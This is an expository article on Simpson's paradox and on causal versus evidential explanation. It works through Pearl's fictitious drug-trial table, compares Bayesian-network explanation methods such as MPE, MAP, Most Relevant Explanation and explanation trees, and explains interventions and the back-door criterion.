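# Causal and Evidential Explanation: Why Giving a Treatment Can Lower Recovery Even When Treated Patients Recover More Often

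## The drug trial and two ways to explain a recovery

An evidential explanation of an event cites a fact because learning it would make the event more probable, while a causal explanation cites a factor because bringing it about would do so. The same facts usually serve for both, which is one reason people seldom notice which kind they are giving. Statisticians and philosophers care about the distinction mainly because of cases where a fact serves for one kind of explanation but not the other, as in a well-known example of a drug trial with 80 patients.

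Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the trial in chapter 6 of his book *Causality* (2000). Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, a version of that chapter which the university later put online, gives these counts:

| | Recovered, with the drug | Recovered, without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
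| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Both men and women recovered less often on the drug than off it. In the pooled data, however, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for patients who took the drug. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses the name a little more broadly, for any association between two variables that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into groups.

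### Who took the drug

The figures are consistent because men were more likely to take the drug and also recover far more often than women, with or without it. Thirty of the 40 men took the drug (75%), but only ten of the 40 women (25%), so the treated group is three-quarters men and the untreated group three-quarters women. Men's recovery rate is 40 points higher than women's both among treated patients (60% against 20%) and among untreated patients (70% against 30%). The share of men is 50 percentage points higher in the treated group, which raises its recovery rate by half of 40 points, or 20, relative to the untreated group. The drug lowers recovery by 10 points for each sex, which leaves the treated group with the 10-point lead in the bottom row.

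An overall recovery rate is an average of the rates in each group, weighted by the group's share of patients. For treated patients that gives 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, and for untreated patients 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an average must lie between the lowest and highest group rates. Depending on the mix of patients, the treated rate could therefore have been anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the untreated rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Because these ranges overlap, the overall comparison can reverse the one within each sex. If both sexes had done worse on the drug than either sex did without it, the overall rate would have been lower for treated patients whatever the mix.

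The counts are fictitious, and Pearl was not the first to print them. Lindley and Novick (1979) had the same table two decades earlier in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*. They name no trial as its source, and they ask the reader to imagine every number multiplied by 10,000, so that small samples are not a concern and the proportions can be treated as probabilities. They suggest that the treatment may have gone mostly to men because the doctor distrusted it and held it back from the women, whose chances were poorer to begin with. In Pearl's version the patients choose for themselves, which does not change the arithmetic. Lindley and Novick also prove in an appendix that if treated patients do better overall but worse in each group, the group that recovers more often must also be the group that takes the treatment more often.

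Reversals occur in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of confirmed cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. It is hard to say how common reversals are. Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman put the chance of one at no more than about 3%, but that figure depends on assumptions about how the tables are generated, and researchers can usually divide their data in many ways, each of which could produce a reversal.

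### Probabilities and arrows

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. The probability of recovery given the drug is written P(recovery | drug), and it is calculated from a table of counts using only the patients who took the drug. Of those 40 patients, 20 recovered, so P(recovery | drug) = 0.5. A probability can have more than one condition. Of the 30 men who took the drug, 18 recovered, so P(recovery | drug, man) = 0.6. *Simpson's paradox* (Murphy, 2006), a set of course notes, gives all six probabilities in the table in this notation.

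The order of the terms in a conditional probability matters. P(recovery | man) is 25 out of 40, about 0.63, while P(man | recovery) is 25 out of 36, about 0.69. P(drug | man) and P(man | drug) are both 0.75, but only because the trial has as many men as patients on the drug, 40 of each.

Nothing in a conditional probability marks which thing brings about which. For that one needs a causal graph, a set of variables with arrows running from each direct cause to its effect and with no way of following the arrows back to where one started. Here there are three variables and three arrows:

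- sex → drug
- sex → recovery
- drug → recovery

A variable's parents are its direct causes. In this graph, sex has no parents, the drug has one (sex), and recovery has two (sex and the drug). Sex is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Add to the graph the probability of each variable given its parents, and the result is a Bayesian network:

| Variable | Parents | Probabilities |
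|---|---|---|
| Sex | none | man 0.5, woman 0.5 |
| Drug | sex | takes it: 0.75 if a man, 0.25 if a woman |
| Recovery | sex, drug | man: 0.6 with the drug, 0.7 without; woman: 0.2 with, 0.3 without |

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) treats such a graph as a procedure for generating patients. The procedure draws a patient's sex at random, then whether the patient is treated, using the probabilities for that sex, then the outcome, using the probabilities for that sex and treatment. The probability of each kind of patient is the product of these three probabilities. A treated man who recovers has probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225, which gives 18 of the 80 patients, as in the table. An untreated woman who does not recover has probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.2625, which gives 21 patients, also as in the table.

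People usually value Bayesian networks because each missing arrow represents an independence between variables, which reduces the number of probabilities needed. This network has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it needs seven probabilities, as many as it would take to state the chances of the eight kinds of patient directly. If some of the arrows are reversed without creating a loop, one can choose new probabilities that reproduce the 80 patients equally well. The counts therefore cannot determine which way the arrows run. People know before they see the table that sex influences who takes the drug and that the drug does not change anyone's sex.

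### Two questions about the same patients

Given the network, we can ask how learning that a patient took the drug changes the patient's chance of recovery. This is the evidential question. Before we learn anything, the chance is 36 out of 80, or 45%. It rises to 50% if we learn that the patient took the drug and falls to 40% if we learn that the patient did not. Pearl points out that this inference is sound, because a patient on the drug is probably a man, and men tend to recover. But the chance rises only because taking the drug is evidence of the patient's sex. If we already know the sex, learning that the patient took the drug lowers the chance of recovery, from 62.5% to 60% for a man and from 27.5% to 20% for a woman.

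The causal question is how giving the drug would affect recovery. Giving patients the drug does not change their sex, so the fact that treated patients are more often men does not help answer this question. If everyone took the drug, 40% would recover, compared with 50% if nobody took it. Pearl calls the evidential condition "given that we see" and the causal condition "given that we do".

The same distinction applies to explanation. *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2012; first presented at a conference in 2008) defines the explanandum as the observed fact to be explained, here a patient's recovery, and an explanatory variable as one whose value an explanation may cite, here sex or the drug. It also distinguishes the explanandum from the full set of observations. Suppose a file shows that the patient is a man and that he recovered. His sex doesn't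 need explaining, but it may be part of the reason he recovered, and a method that treats both facts as things to explain can no longer cite it.

An evidential explanation is useful for guessing what happened. Suppose we know only that a patient in the trial recovered, and we have to guess the patient's sex and treatment. Half of the 36 patients who recovered were men who took the drug, so that combination is the best guess. A causal explanation is useful for knowing what would change the outcome. The drug lowers the chance of recovery for both men and women, so a doctor who mistook the best guess for the reason the patient recovered, and prescribed the drug, would lower the next patient's chances.

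Nielsen and colleagues accept only causal explanations, in which intervening to set the cited factors should make the thing explained more likely. In their example, "The grass is wet because it rained" is acceptable because making it rain would wet the grass. "It rained because the grass is wet" is not, because wetting the grass would not make it rain, even though wet grass is excellent evidence of rain. This requirement seems right for anyone who plans to act on the explanation. But the clerk doesn't plan to, and it would be odd to tell him that his best guess is mistaken because the drug is harmful.

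### Where the paradox and the table come from

Reports of the effect predate its name. In 1899, Karl Pearson and two colleagues remarked that a mixture of two closely allied races can show a correlation between characters that are uncorrelated in each, which "must come as rather a shock" to people who take all correlation for cause and effect. Yule's *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903) also described an association that appears in the whole but not in the parts. His later textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, has a hospital example similar to the drug trial. Of 100 male and 100 female patients, 30% of the males and 60% of the females die. A new treatment goes to 80% of the males and 40% of the females, and the results are published without distinguishing the sexes. If the treatment has no effect, 48 of the 120 treated patients die (40%)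 and 42 of the 80 untreated patients die (52.5%), so the treatment appears to reduce deaths.

A full reversal, in which every group shows one trend and the total shows the opposite, first appeared in 1934 as an exercise in a logic textbook by the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. According to Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), Nagel suspected that he got it from Yule's book.

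The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, but his own example shows an association disappearing, not reversing, when two groups are combined. *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson 1951) imagines a pack of 52 cards, some of them dirty because a baby has been playing with them. Among both the dirty cards and the clean ones, red cards are more often plain (not a king, queen or knave) than black cards are. The whole pack shows no such association, and it obviously gives the sensible answer. Simpson then keeps the same numbers and renames the classes. Dirty and clean become male and female, plain and court become treated and untreated, and red and black become alive and dead. Now the treatment helps both males and females but makes no difference overall, and this time Simpson thinks it would be foolish to dismiss the treatment. He noticed that the numbers alone do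 not determine which table to trust, but he did not pursue the point. The word "paradox" came from Colin Blyth in 1972.

Lindley and Novick asked whether a new patient of unknown sex should be expected to do better on the treatment or the control. They chose the control, despite the combined figures. Novick later pointed out that, on a naive reading of the table, a doctor would withhold the drug from a patient known to be a man or known to be a woman, but give it to a patient whose sex was unknown. He called this rule ridiculous. Lindley and Novick justified their answer by exchangeability, the judgment that a new patient can stand in for those already on record, and mentioned causality only as a useful guide to that judgment. Pearl complains that their real reasons were causal, and it is hard to disagree.

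Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher then at Stanford, approached the problem by asking which actions are effective. She begins with a letter in which her insurance company noted that its policyholders live longer than other people but conceded that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. She adds that spraying oil on swamps works against malaria, while burying contaminated blankets does not. Cartwright argues that telling effective strategies from useless ones requires causal laws, which no set of facts about associations can replace, and that explanation requires them too. She proposes that a cause raises the probability of its effect in every situation where the other causes are held fixed. For the 80 patients, this means looking at men and women separately.

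Pearl's book gave these ideas a notation and a set of rules for graphs. Pearl attributes the reversal to confounding, but Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that some cases of the paradox do not arise from it. Their objection is unlikely to apply to the drug trial, where sex is by stipulation a common cause of treatment and recovery.

In 2008, Nielsen and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich used the table as one of three test cases for comparing methods that pick out the best explanation of an observation in a Bayesian network. The observation to be explained was recovery. Every method they tried treated being a man as part of the explanation. Two of them, both based on ordinary conditional probabilities, also included taking the drug in their top explanation. Nielsen and colleagues counted this as a failure because it goes against the natural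 idea of explanation, but they relied on their own sense of what is natural. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, noted that rival researchers had conflicting intuitions about such cases, and asked online volunteers instead. One version of their experiment replaced the patients with aliens, sex with a genetic risk factor, and the drug with a vaccine.

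## Explaining the recovery with conditional probabilities

Most methods for explaining an observation in a Bayesian network score the candidate explanations with ordinary conditional probabilities. In the drug trial, the observation is that a patient recovered. The patient's sex and treatment are not recorded, so there are four possible combinations to score.

| Group | Patients | Recovery rate | Recovered | Share of the 36 recoveries |
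|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, took the drug | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Woman, no drug | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Man, no drug | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Woman, took the drug | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.06 |

A group's share of all 80 patients is its prior probability, and its share of the 36 recoveries is its posterior probability. Its recovery rate is the likelihood, the probability of the explanandum given the group. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The methods differ mainly in which of these quantities they use.

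### The most probable explanation

The most probable explanation (MPE) is the assignment of values to all the unobserved variables that has the highest posterior probability. Pearl described it in a 1988 book. In the drug trial, the MPE is "man, took the drug", which has probability 0.50 given recovery.

The drug is part of the explanation because most men took it. Untreated men were more likely to recover than treated men, 70% against 60%, but 30 men were treated and only 10 were not, so 18 treated men recovered and 7 untreated men did.

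An MPE must also give a value to every unobserved variable, relevant or not. In a network that Nielsen and colleagues used to explain why a student failed a course, the MPE listed six facts, including that the student's practical work was good. Diagnostic networks can have hundreds of variables, and even the best complete assignment may then have a probability of around one in a million (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2009, *Most Relevant Explanation*).

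Which explanation is most probable can also depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, discuss an example by Shimony in which Mr Smith either goes hiking or stays at home on his holiday, and survives. The probability that he is healthy, goes hiking and survives is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.71, so "healthy, went hiking" is easily the most probable explanation. If the model instead lists 100 similar trails separately, each trail gets a hundredth of that probability, about 0.007, and "unhealthy, stayed at home" becomes the most probable explanation, at 0.144.

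The same trick works on the drug trial. If the drug had come in three batches, spread evenly over the patients, the 18 recovered men who took it would split into three groups of six. The most probable explanation would then be "woman, no drug", with nine recovered patients, although nobody's treatment or recovery had changed.

### Leaving variables out

Maximum a posteriori assignment (MAP) avoids some of this by finding the most probable values of only some of the unobserved variables, the explanation set, and summing over the rest. If the set contains only sex, we add the probabilities for recovered men on and off the drug, 0.50 + 0.19, and get "man" with probability 0.69. If it contains only treatment, we get "took the drug" with probability 0.56. This is arguably a worse answer than the MPE because it leaves out the patient's sex, the one fact that would explain why drug-takers did well.

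Somebody therefore has to choose the explanation set, and they can't choose it by probability. "Man" is always at least as probable as "man, took the drug", since it covers every patient that the longer description covers. In *Most Inforbable Explanations*, Kwisthout gives the example of a patient with a cough and painful breathing. "The patient is ill" might have probability 0.95 and "the patient has pneumonia" 0.8, but a doctor would want the second. Kwisthout looks for explanations that are probable, leave few possibilities open, and are short to state. In the drug trial, the last requirement helps rule out strange explanations such as "a man on the drug or a woman off it", which is more probable than "man" (0.75 against 0.69) and also leaves two of the four groups open.

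MAP is much harder to compute than MPE. An MPE program can replace the sums in the standard algorithm for updating probabilities with maximums, while MAP needs sums over some variables and maximums over others. Park's *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2002) concludes that one can't guarantee exact or approximate solutions, even under very restricted conditions. Park still treats MAP as important because MPE is not always suitable for giving explanations. The difficulty doesn't arise with only two unobserved variables.

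A variable that MAP sums out may still matter to the answer. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) proposes testing for this by asking whether the best explanation would have been different if we had observed the variable. In the drug trial, if we learn that the recovered patient took the drug, "man" becomes more probable, at 18 out of 20. If we learn that the patient did not, "woman" becomes the better answer, at 9 out of 16. So the explanation "man" depends on the treatment, though it doesn't mention the drug. The test helps us decide what else to find out about the patient, but it doesn't show whether the drug works.

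### Comparing an explanation with its alternatives

In 2007 Changhe Yuan and Tsai-Ching Lu proposed a method called Most Relevant Explanation. It considers explanations of any length and picks the one with the highest generalized Bayes factor (GBF), which is the probability of the explanandum if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false:

GBF(h) = P(recovery | h) / P(recovery | not h)

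The drug trial has eight candidate explanations. For each candidate h, we divide the recovery rate among patients who fit h by the rate among all other patients, or "not h". For "man", this is 25/40 divided by 11/40, or 2.27. For "man, no drug", "not h" covers the other 70 patients, of whom 29 recovered.

| Explanation | Recovery rate if true | Recovery rate if false | GBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.625 | 0.275 | 2.27 |
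| Man, no drug | 0.700 | 0.414 | 1.69 |
| Man, took the drug | 0.600 | 0.360 | 1.67 |
| Took the drug | 0.500 | 0.400 | 1.25 |
| No drug | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Woman, no drug | 0.300 | 0.540 | 0.56 |
| Woman | 0.275 | 0.625 | 0.44 |
| Woman, took the drug | 0.200 | 0.486 | 0.41 |

The top answer is sensible. But "took the drug" scores above 1, which counts in its favour, and "no drug" scores below 1. The drug scores well because the score compares 40 treated patients, mostly men, with 40 untreated patients, mostly women, which also made the pooled table misleading.

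Nielsen and colleagues report three of these scores, 2.27 for "man", 1.68 for "man, no drug" and 1.25 for "took the drug". The formula they print gives only the posterior odds, which are the probability that the explanation is true given the recovery divided by the probability that it is false given the recovery. The GBF also divides this by the prior odds. The two formulas give the same score for "man" and "took the drug", because each describes half of the patients and so has prior odds of 1. For "man, no drug", the printed formula would give 7/29, or 0.24, so they must have calculated the full GBF. Their list also leaves out "man, took the drug", which should be third with a score of 1.67.

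The GBF divides by the recovery rate among the alternatives to keep explanations short. Likelihood alone can't do this, because adding an irrelevant fact leaves it unchanged. A man born on a Tuesday has the same 62.5% chance of recovery as any other man. But his GBF is only 1.43, because men born on other days now count among the alternatives and raise that group's recovery rate. Yuan and colleagues prove that adding an irrelevant fact always lowers the GBF of an explanation that the observation has made more probable.

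Yuan and colleagues also give a rule for relevant facts. Among the patients who fit the explanation so far, they divide the recovery rate of those with the new fact by the rate of those without it, and call this ratio the conditional Bayes factor. The new fact raises the score only if the ratio is greater than the prior probability that the original explanation is false divided by the posterior probability that it is false. For "man" this threshold is 0.5/0.306, or 1.64. Among men, the ratio is 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, for "no drug" and 0.86 for "took the drug". Both are below the threshold, so adding either fact to "man" would not raise the score.

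Nielsen and colleagues objected that the drug appears as an explanation further down the ranking. Yuan and colleagues have since added rules for producing a list, which drop an explanation if a shorter version scores at least as high or a longer version scores higher. The rules drop "took the drug" because adding "man" raises the score, and they drop "man, took the drug" because "man" alone scores higher still. Of the eight candidates, only "man" remains.

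This answers the objection for this list of candidates, but applying the rules does not reveal that the drug is harmful. If the trial had not recorded sex, there would be only two candidates, and Most Relevant Explanation would pick "took the drug", with a score of 1.25.

None of the scores is high. Yuan and colleagues reprint a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "barely worth mentioning". They think a good explanation should make an observation less surprising, and a recovery isn't very surprising when 45% of patients recover.

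Checking all the candidates is easy here, but each additional two-valued variable roughly triples their number, and 20 such variables give about 3.5 billion. Zhu and Yuan (2016), in *Exact Algorithms for MRE Inference*, gave the first exact methods that avoid checking every candidate.

### Explanation trees

Flores, Gámez and Moral (2005), in *Abductive Inference in Bayesian Networks*, wanted a set of explanations that don't overlap, together cover every possibility, and go into detail only where it helps. They build a tree in which each node is an explanatory variable and each branch out of it is one of the variable's values. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf, where the branching ends, is an explanation, and its score is its posterior probability. The explanation with the highest score is the best.

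The algorithm chooses the next variable using mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Given the explanandum and the path so far, it adds up each remaining explanatory variable's mutual information with all the remaining explanatory variables, including itself, and picks the variable with the largest total. A variable's mutual information with itself is its uncertainty, or entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin.

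The drug trial has two explanatory variables, treatment and sex. Their mutual information with each other counts equally for both, so the one with more entropy goes at the top of the tree. Among the 36 recovered patients, treatment splits 20 to 16, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, and sex splits 25 to 11, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. Treatment therefore comes first.

The algorithm then decides whether to divide each branch by sex. Flores and colleagues add the last remaining variable, here sex, only if it is at least as uncertain as a split of one third to two thirds. Of the 20 recovered patients who took the drug, 18 were men, which is too lopsided, so that branch ends at "took the drug", with probability 0.56. The 16 recovered patients who did not take it were seven men and nine women, so the algorithm divides that branch. Under the original rules, the best explanation of the recovery is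 therefore the drug alone.

Nielsen and colleagues ran their own version, which split both branches and produced "man, took the drug", with a score of 0.50. A tree that splits on both variables in every branch will always give this answer, whichever variable comes first, because its four leaves are the four groups in the first table and each leaf's score is its group's share in the last column.

Nielsen and colleagues object that the selection rule measures how much a variable reveals about the other explanatory variables, when it should measure how much the variable reveals about the explanandum. The drug trial supports their objection. Sex and treatment share 0.188 bits of information among the 36 recovered patients and 0.189 bits among all 80 patients. The rule therefore reflects almost entirely the fact that men took the drug more often than women, which would be true even if the drug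 had no effect.

The rule also ignores the direction of the arrows. In a network of lung diseases, Nielsen and colleagues asked for explanations of an abnormal X-ray. On the branch without lung cancer, the tree next used shortness of breath, which is another effect of the same diseases and cannot cause an abnormal X-ray. Flores and colleagues defend the trees as a first step and suggest telling the user whether each explanation raises the probability of the thing explained. That check would not have ruled out the drug as an explanation of recovery, since the recovery rate is 50% among patients who took it and 45% overall.

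### Two ways to credit a harmful drug

The drug appears in these explanations for two unrelated reasons, which are easier to tell apart if we keep the four recovery rates fixed and change who takes the drug.

| Who takes the drug | Most probable explanation | GBF of "took the drug" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of men, 25% of women (the trial) | Man, took the drug (0.50) | 1.25 |
| 50% of men, 50% of women | Man, no drug (0.39) | 0.80 |
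| 75% of men, 75% of women | Man, took the drug (0.53) | 0.80 |

When men and women take the drug equally often, sex is no longer a confounder, and the drug's GBF falls to 0.80, as it should for a drug that cuts the recovery rate from 50% to 40%. The MPE still gives the drug as the explanation for recovery whenever most people take it, because common things tend to have higher posterior probabilities, however carefully the treatment is assigned.

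The GBF has a milder form of the same bias. In the last row, "man, took the drug" scores 1.88 and "man, no drug" scores only 1.81, although untreated men recover more often. Because treated men are the larger group, they are compared with a group that is mostly women, while untreated men are compared with a group that includes all 30 treated men. For similar reasons, the two scores are nearly equal in the actual trial (1.67 and 1.69).

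Confounding causes the other error, and the GBF doesn't prevent it because a likelihood ratio compares the patients as they happen to be. In the lung-disease network, a close parallel, bronchitis doesn't cause abnormal X-rays, but smoking causes both bronchitis and lung cancer, and lung cancer causes abnormal X-rays. Yuan and colleagues found that Most Relevant Explanation listed bronchitis third among its explanations of an abnormal X-ray, with a GBF of 1.25, the same as the drug's. They correctly explain the score and point out that it is small, but real causes can have small scores too, so a small score isn't a sign of confounding.

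The philosopher J. M. Joyce calls it too bold to conjecture that causes always provide evidence about their effects. If the conjecture were true, someone convinced that the drug hinders recovery would have evidence that a patient who took it will not recover. But in the trial, learning that a patient took the drug should lead that person to raise their estimate of the patient's chance of recovery from 45% to 50%.

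Conditioning on sex removes the error. The conditional Bayes factor of the drug is 0.86 among men and 0.67 among women, both below 1. However, we cannot tell from the probabilities alone that sex is the variable to condition on.

### The case for the evidential methods

For some purposes, the posterior probability is what we want. Someone guessing the sex and treatment of each of the 36 recovered patients would win 18 times by always betting on "man, took the drug", but only seven times by always betting on "man, no drug", even though that group had the best chance of recovery.

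Diagnosis is often like this, since a doctor needs to know which disease the patient has, and a rare disease that always produces the symptoms may still be unlikely. Kwisthout describes a patient with a 48% probability of having only chronic bronchitis, 37% only emphysema and 10% both. Chronic bronchitis alone is the most probable of these, but Kwisthout would settle for the broader diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which covers all three cases and has a probability of 95%.

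The evidential methods also don't need a causal graph. Every score in this section would be the same in any network that fits the data from the 80 patients, whichever way its arrows run. Yuan and colleagues point out that in many fields nobody has yet worked out what causes what, and that insisting on causal explanations would leave those fields with no explanations at all. That is a fair point about which explanations are available, but in such a field nobody could tell whether the drug scored 1.25 because of its own effect or because of the men who took it.

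Yuan and colleagues add that some why-questions aren't about causes. If someone says that it rained last night and you ask why they think so, "the grass is wet" is a good answer. Nielsen and colleagues reject wet grass as an explanation of the rain. Both judgments seem right, because asking why someone believes it rained is a request for evidence, while asking why it rained is a request for a cause. Yuan and colleagues say they don't want to settle the wider debate, and they intend their method for both causal and non-causal settings.

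Yuan and colleagues' argument for Most Relevant Explanation rests mainly on tests in five small networks. In the hiking example, the method gave "healthy" as the explanation for Mr Smith's survival, with the same score, whether the model had one hiking option or 100 trails. But its explanation for his death changed from "unhealthy, went hiking" with one hiking option to "unhealthy" with 100 separate trails. They judged most of the answers by their own intuition, as Nielsen and colleagues had, but the method also matched the judgments of Pacer and colleagues' volunteers better than MPE or Flores's trees did.

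Yuan and colleagues also compared Most Relevant Explanation with the causal explanation tree, Nielsen and colleagues' own method, which in the drug trial ranks not taking the drug above taking it. They found the tree good at picking out single important variables, but it can miss causes that work only in combination because it adds one variable at a time. In one circuit, current flows if gate A is faulty, or if gate B and either C or D are faulty. Most Relevant Explanation ranked B with C first, with a score of 42.6, ahead of A at 39.4 and B with D at 35.9. Both kinds of tree started with A and found neither pair.

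Another complaint is that every explanation in a tree has to start with the variable at the top. In the causal tree, an explanation of shortness of breath by tuberculosis had to begin with the absence of bronchitis and lung cancer. Adding one variable at a time causes no problem in the drug trial, since sex matters much more than the drug and comes first in the causal tree. But "no drug" can't be an explanation by itself in a tree that starts with sex, even though avoiding the drug helps both men and women.

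## What giving the drug does, and which variables to hold fixed

Once we define what it means to give someone the drug, we can tell from the causal graph, but not from the counts of the 80 patients, that sex is the variable to condition on.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so it no longer depends on its usual causes. Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x. In the trial, patients chose whether to take the drug, and men chose it more often. If a doctor gives it to everyone, a patient's sex no longer affects whether the patient takes it. On the graph, do(drug) therefore deletes the arrow from sex to the drug but keeps the arrows from sex to recovery and from the drug to recovery. Men still recover more often than women, and the drug's effect on men and its effect on women don't change.

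The textbook chapter *Graphical Causal Models* describes conditioning as selecting some of the cases the old mechanisms produced, and intervening as producing new cases. P(recovery | do(drug)) is therefore the recovery rate we would see if all 80 patients took the drug, not just the 40 who chose it.

### Dropping a factor

Fong (2012), in *Causal Theories*, gives the general rule for a Bayesian network: the probability of any complete set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the trial this is

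P(sex, drug, recovery) = P(sex) × P(drug | sex) × P(recovery | sex, drug)

After an intervention on the drug, the middle factor no longer describes anything, because sex has stopped influencing who takes it. We strike it out and keep the rest. The shortened product is known as the truncated factorization:

P(sex, recovery | do(drug)) = P(sex) × P(recovery | sex, drug)

Adding up over the two sexes gives the recovery rate.

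- Everyone takes the drug: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40
- Nobody takes the drug: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Of 80 patients, 32 would recover in the first case and 40 in the second, against 36 in the actual trial.

The same step works for any treatment x in any causal graph. Write pa for the values of the treatment's parents and v for the values of all the variables together. Striking out the treatment's factor is the same as dividing P(v) by P(x | pa). But P(v) equals P(v | x, pa) × P(x | pa) × P(pa), so the division cancels the middle term. If we then add up over every variable except the outcome y, we get

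P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) × P(pa)

where the sum runs over all the values the parents can take. This is adjustment for the treatment's parents. An ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x), averages exactly the same rates but weights them by P(pa | x). In the trial, seeing and doing both average 60% for treated men and 20% for treated women. Seeing gives the men a weight of 0.75, their share of the treated group, and doing gives them 0.5, their share of all patients.

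Dividing by P(x | pa) also lets us adjust the counts directly. Three-quarters of the men took the drug, so each treated man counts as 1/0.75 men. Only a quarter of the women did, so each treated woman counts as four. The 18 treated men who recovered then count as 24, and the two treated women who recovered count as eight, which again gives 32 out of 80. If no woman had taken the drug, there would be no treated women to represent the rest, and the formula would be undefined.

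The share of men differs between the treated and untreated groups, which adds 20 points to the drug's apparent effect, 10 from each group. The recovery rate was 50% among treated patients, compared with 40% if all patients took the drug, and 40% among untreated patients, compared with 50% if no patients took it. The drug itself lowers recovery by 10 points, so the observed difference is −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10.

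This assumes that the four recovery rates would stay the same if patients no longer had a choice. Pearl stresses that the trial's patients selected their own treatment while a new patient receives it "by decree", and that we need causal assumptions to know which probabilities would change as a result. Suppose the men who refused the drug did so because they already felt better. Their initial health would then be a common cause of treatment and recovery that the graph omits. The 70% recovery rate of untreated men would partly reflect that health, so we could not expect the same rate if no men were treated.

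### Which paths to block

Adjusting for the parents is always correct, but the data may not include them. To find other variables we could adjust for instead, we need to know how dependence travels along a graph. A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. Where a path passes through a variable, the arrows can meet in three ways.

In a fork, the middle variable causes both of its neighbours, as in drug ← sex → recovery. Suppose the drug did nothing, and 65% of men and 25% of women recovered. If men made up 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, 55% of treated patients would recover and 35% of untreated ones. This 20-point gap would come entirely through the fork. It would disappear if we compared men with men and women with women, because conditioning on the middle variable of a fork blocks the path.

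In a chain, such as drug → blood pressure → recovery, the first variable affects the last through the middle one. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks this path too. If the drug worked only by improving blood pressure, it would make no difference to recovery among patients with the same blood pressure.

A collider, by contrast, blocks a path until we condition on it. If two fair coins are tossed independently and a bell rings when either lands heads, knowing how the first coin landed doesn't help us predict the second. But once we hear the bell, a tail on the first coin means the second landed heads, while a head on the first leaves the second equally likely to be heads or tails. Conditioning on the bell opens the path coin → bell ← coin. Conditioning on evidence of the bell has a similar but weaker effect. If a neighbour complains 80% of the time when the bell rings and 20% of the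 time when it doesn't, then after a complaint, a tail on the first coin makes a head on the second 80% likely, and a head on the first leaves it at 50%.

In a more everyday example from Fong, whether you like a food is independent of whether it is healthy, but both affect what you choose to eat. Among the foods you eat, all the ones you dislike are healthy, since you would have no other reason to eat them, but only 57% of the ones you like are healthy.

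These rules combine into a test called d-separation. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider such that neither it nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly, is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S, whatever probabilities we attach to the graph. If some path stays open, they will usually be dependent, though influences along different paths can happen to cancel. (Setting a variable from outside can also block a path, and it does so without opening colliders, because it cuts the arrows that lead into them.)

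To find the effect of a treatment, we want to block every path that creates a misleading association and leave open the ones that carry the treatment's influence. The misleading ones to worry about start with an arrow into the treatment, so Pearl calls them back-door paths. His back-door criterion says that a set Z is enough to adjust for if

1. no variable in Z is an effect of the treatment, direct or indirect, and
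2. Z blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

If both conditions hold, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), which is the earlier formula with Z in place of the parents. The treatment's parents always meet both conditions. They can't be effects of the treatment, because the graph has no loops. Every back-door path leaves the treatment through a parent, and that parent is never a collider on the path because its arrow points at the treatment, so holding the parent fixed blocks the path.

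Other sets may also pass. If men and women were on different wards, and the drug was more popular on the men's ward, the path would be drug ← ward ← sex → recovery. Ward would then be the parent of drug, but we could adjust for either ward or sex. We can ignore a patient's diet if it affects recovery but has nothing to do with taking the drug, because it is then not on any back-door path. Cartwright's stricter rule required holding fixed all the other causes of the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier writers suspected that this was more than they needed but had no general account of which variables were enough.

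Adjusting for more variables does not always bring an estimate closer to the true effect. Pearl describes a graph with five extra variables in which the association can reverse each time we adjust for another one, and the right answer alternates between the combined and the divided data. For example, students who smoke might get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once we also divide them by their parents' income. All three patterns could be correct descriptions of the students, but we need a causal graph to tell which, if any, gives the effect of smoking.

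### The causal sure-thing principle

Novick thought it ridiculous to withhold the drug from men and from women but give it to patients of unknown sex. Pearl proved that no drug could justify such a rule. His causal sure-thing principle says that an action that raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. The same holds for lowering the probability, which is the case that applies to the drug trial.

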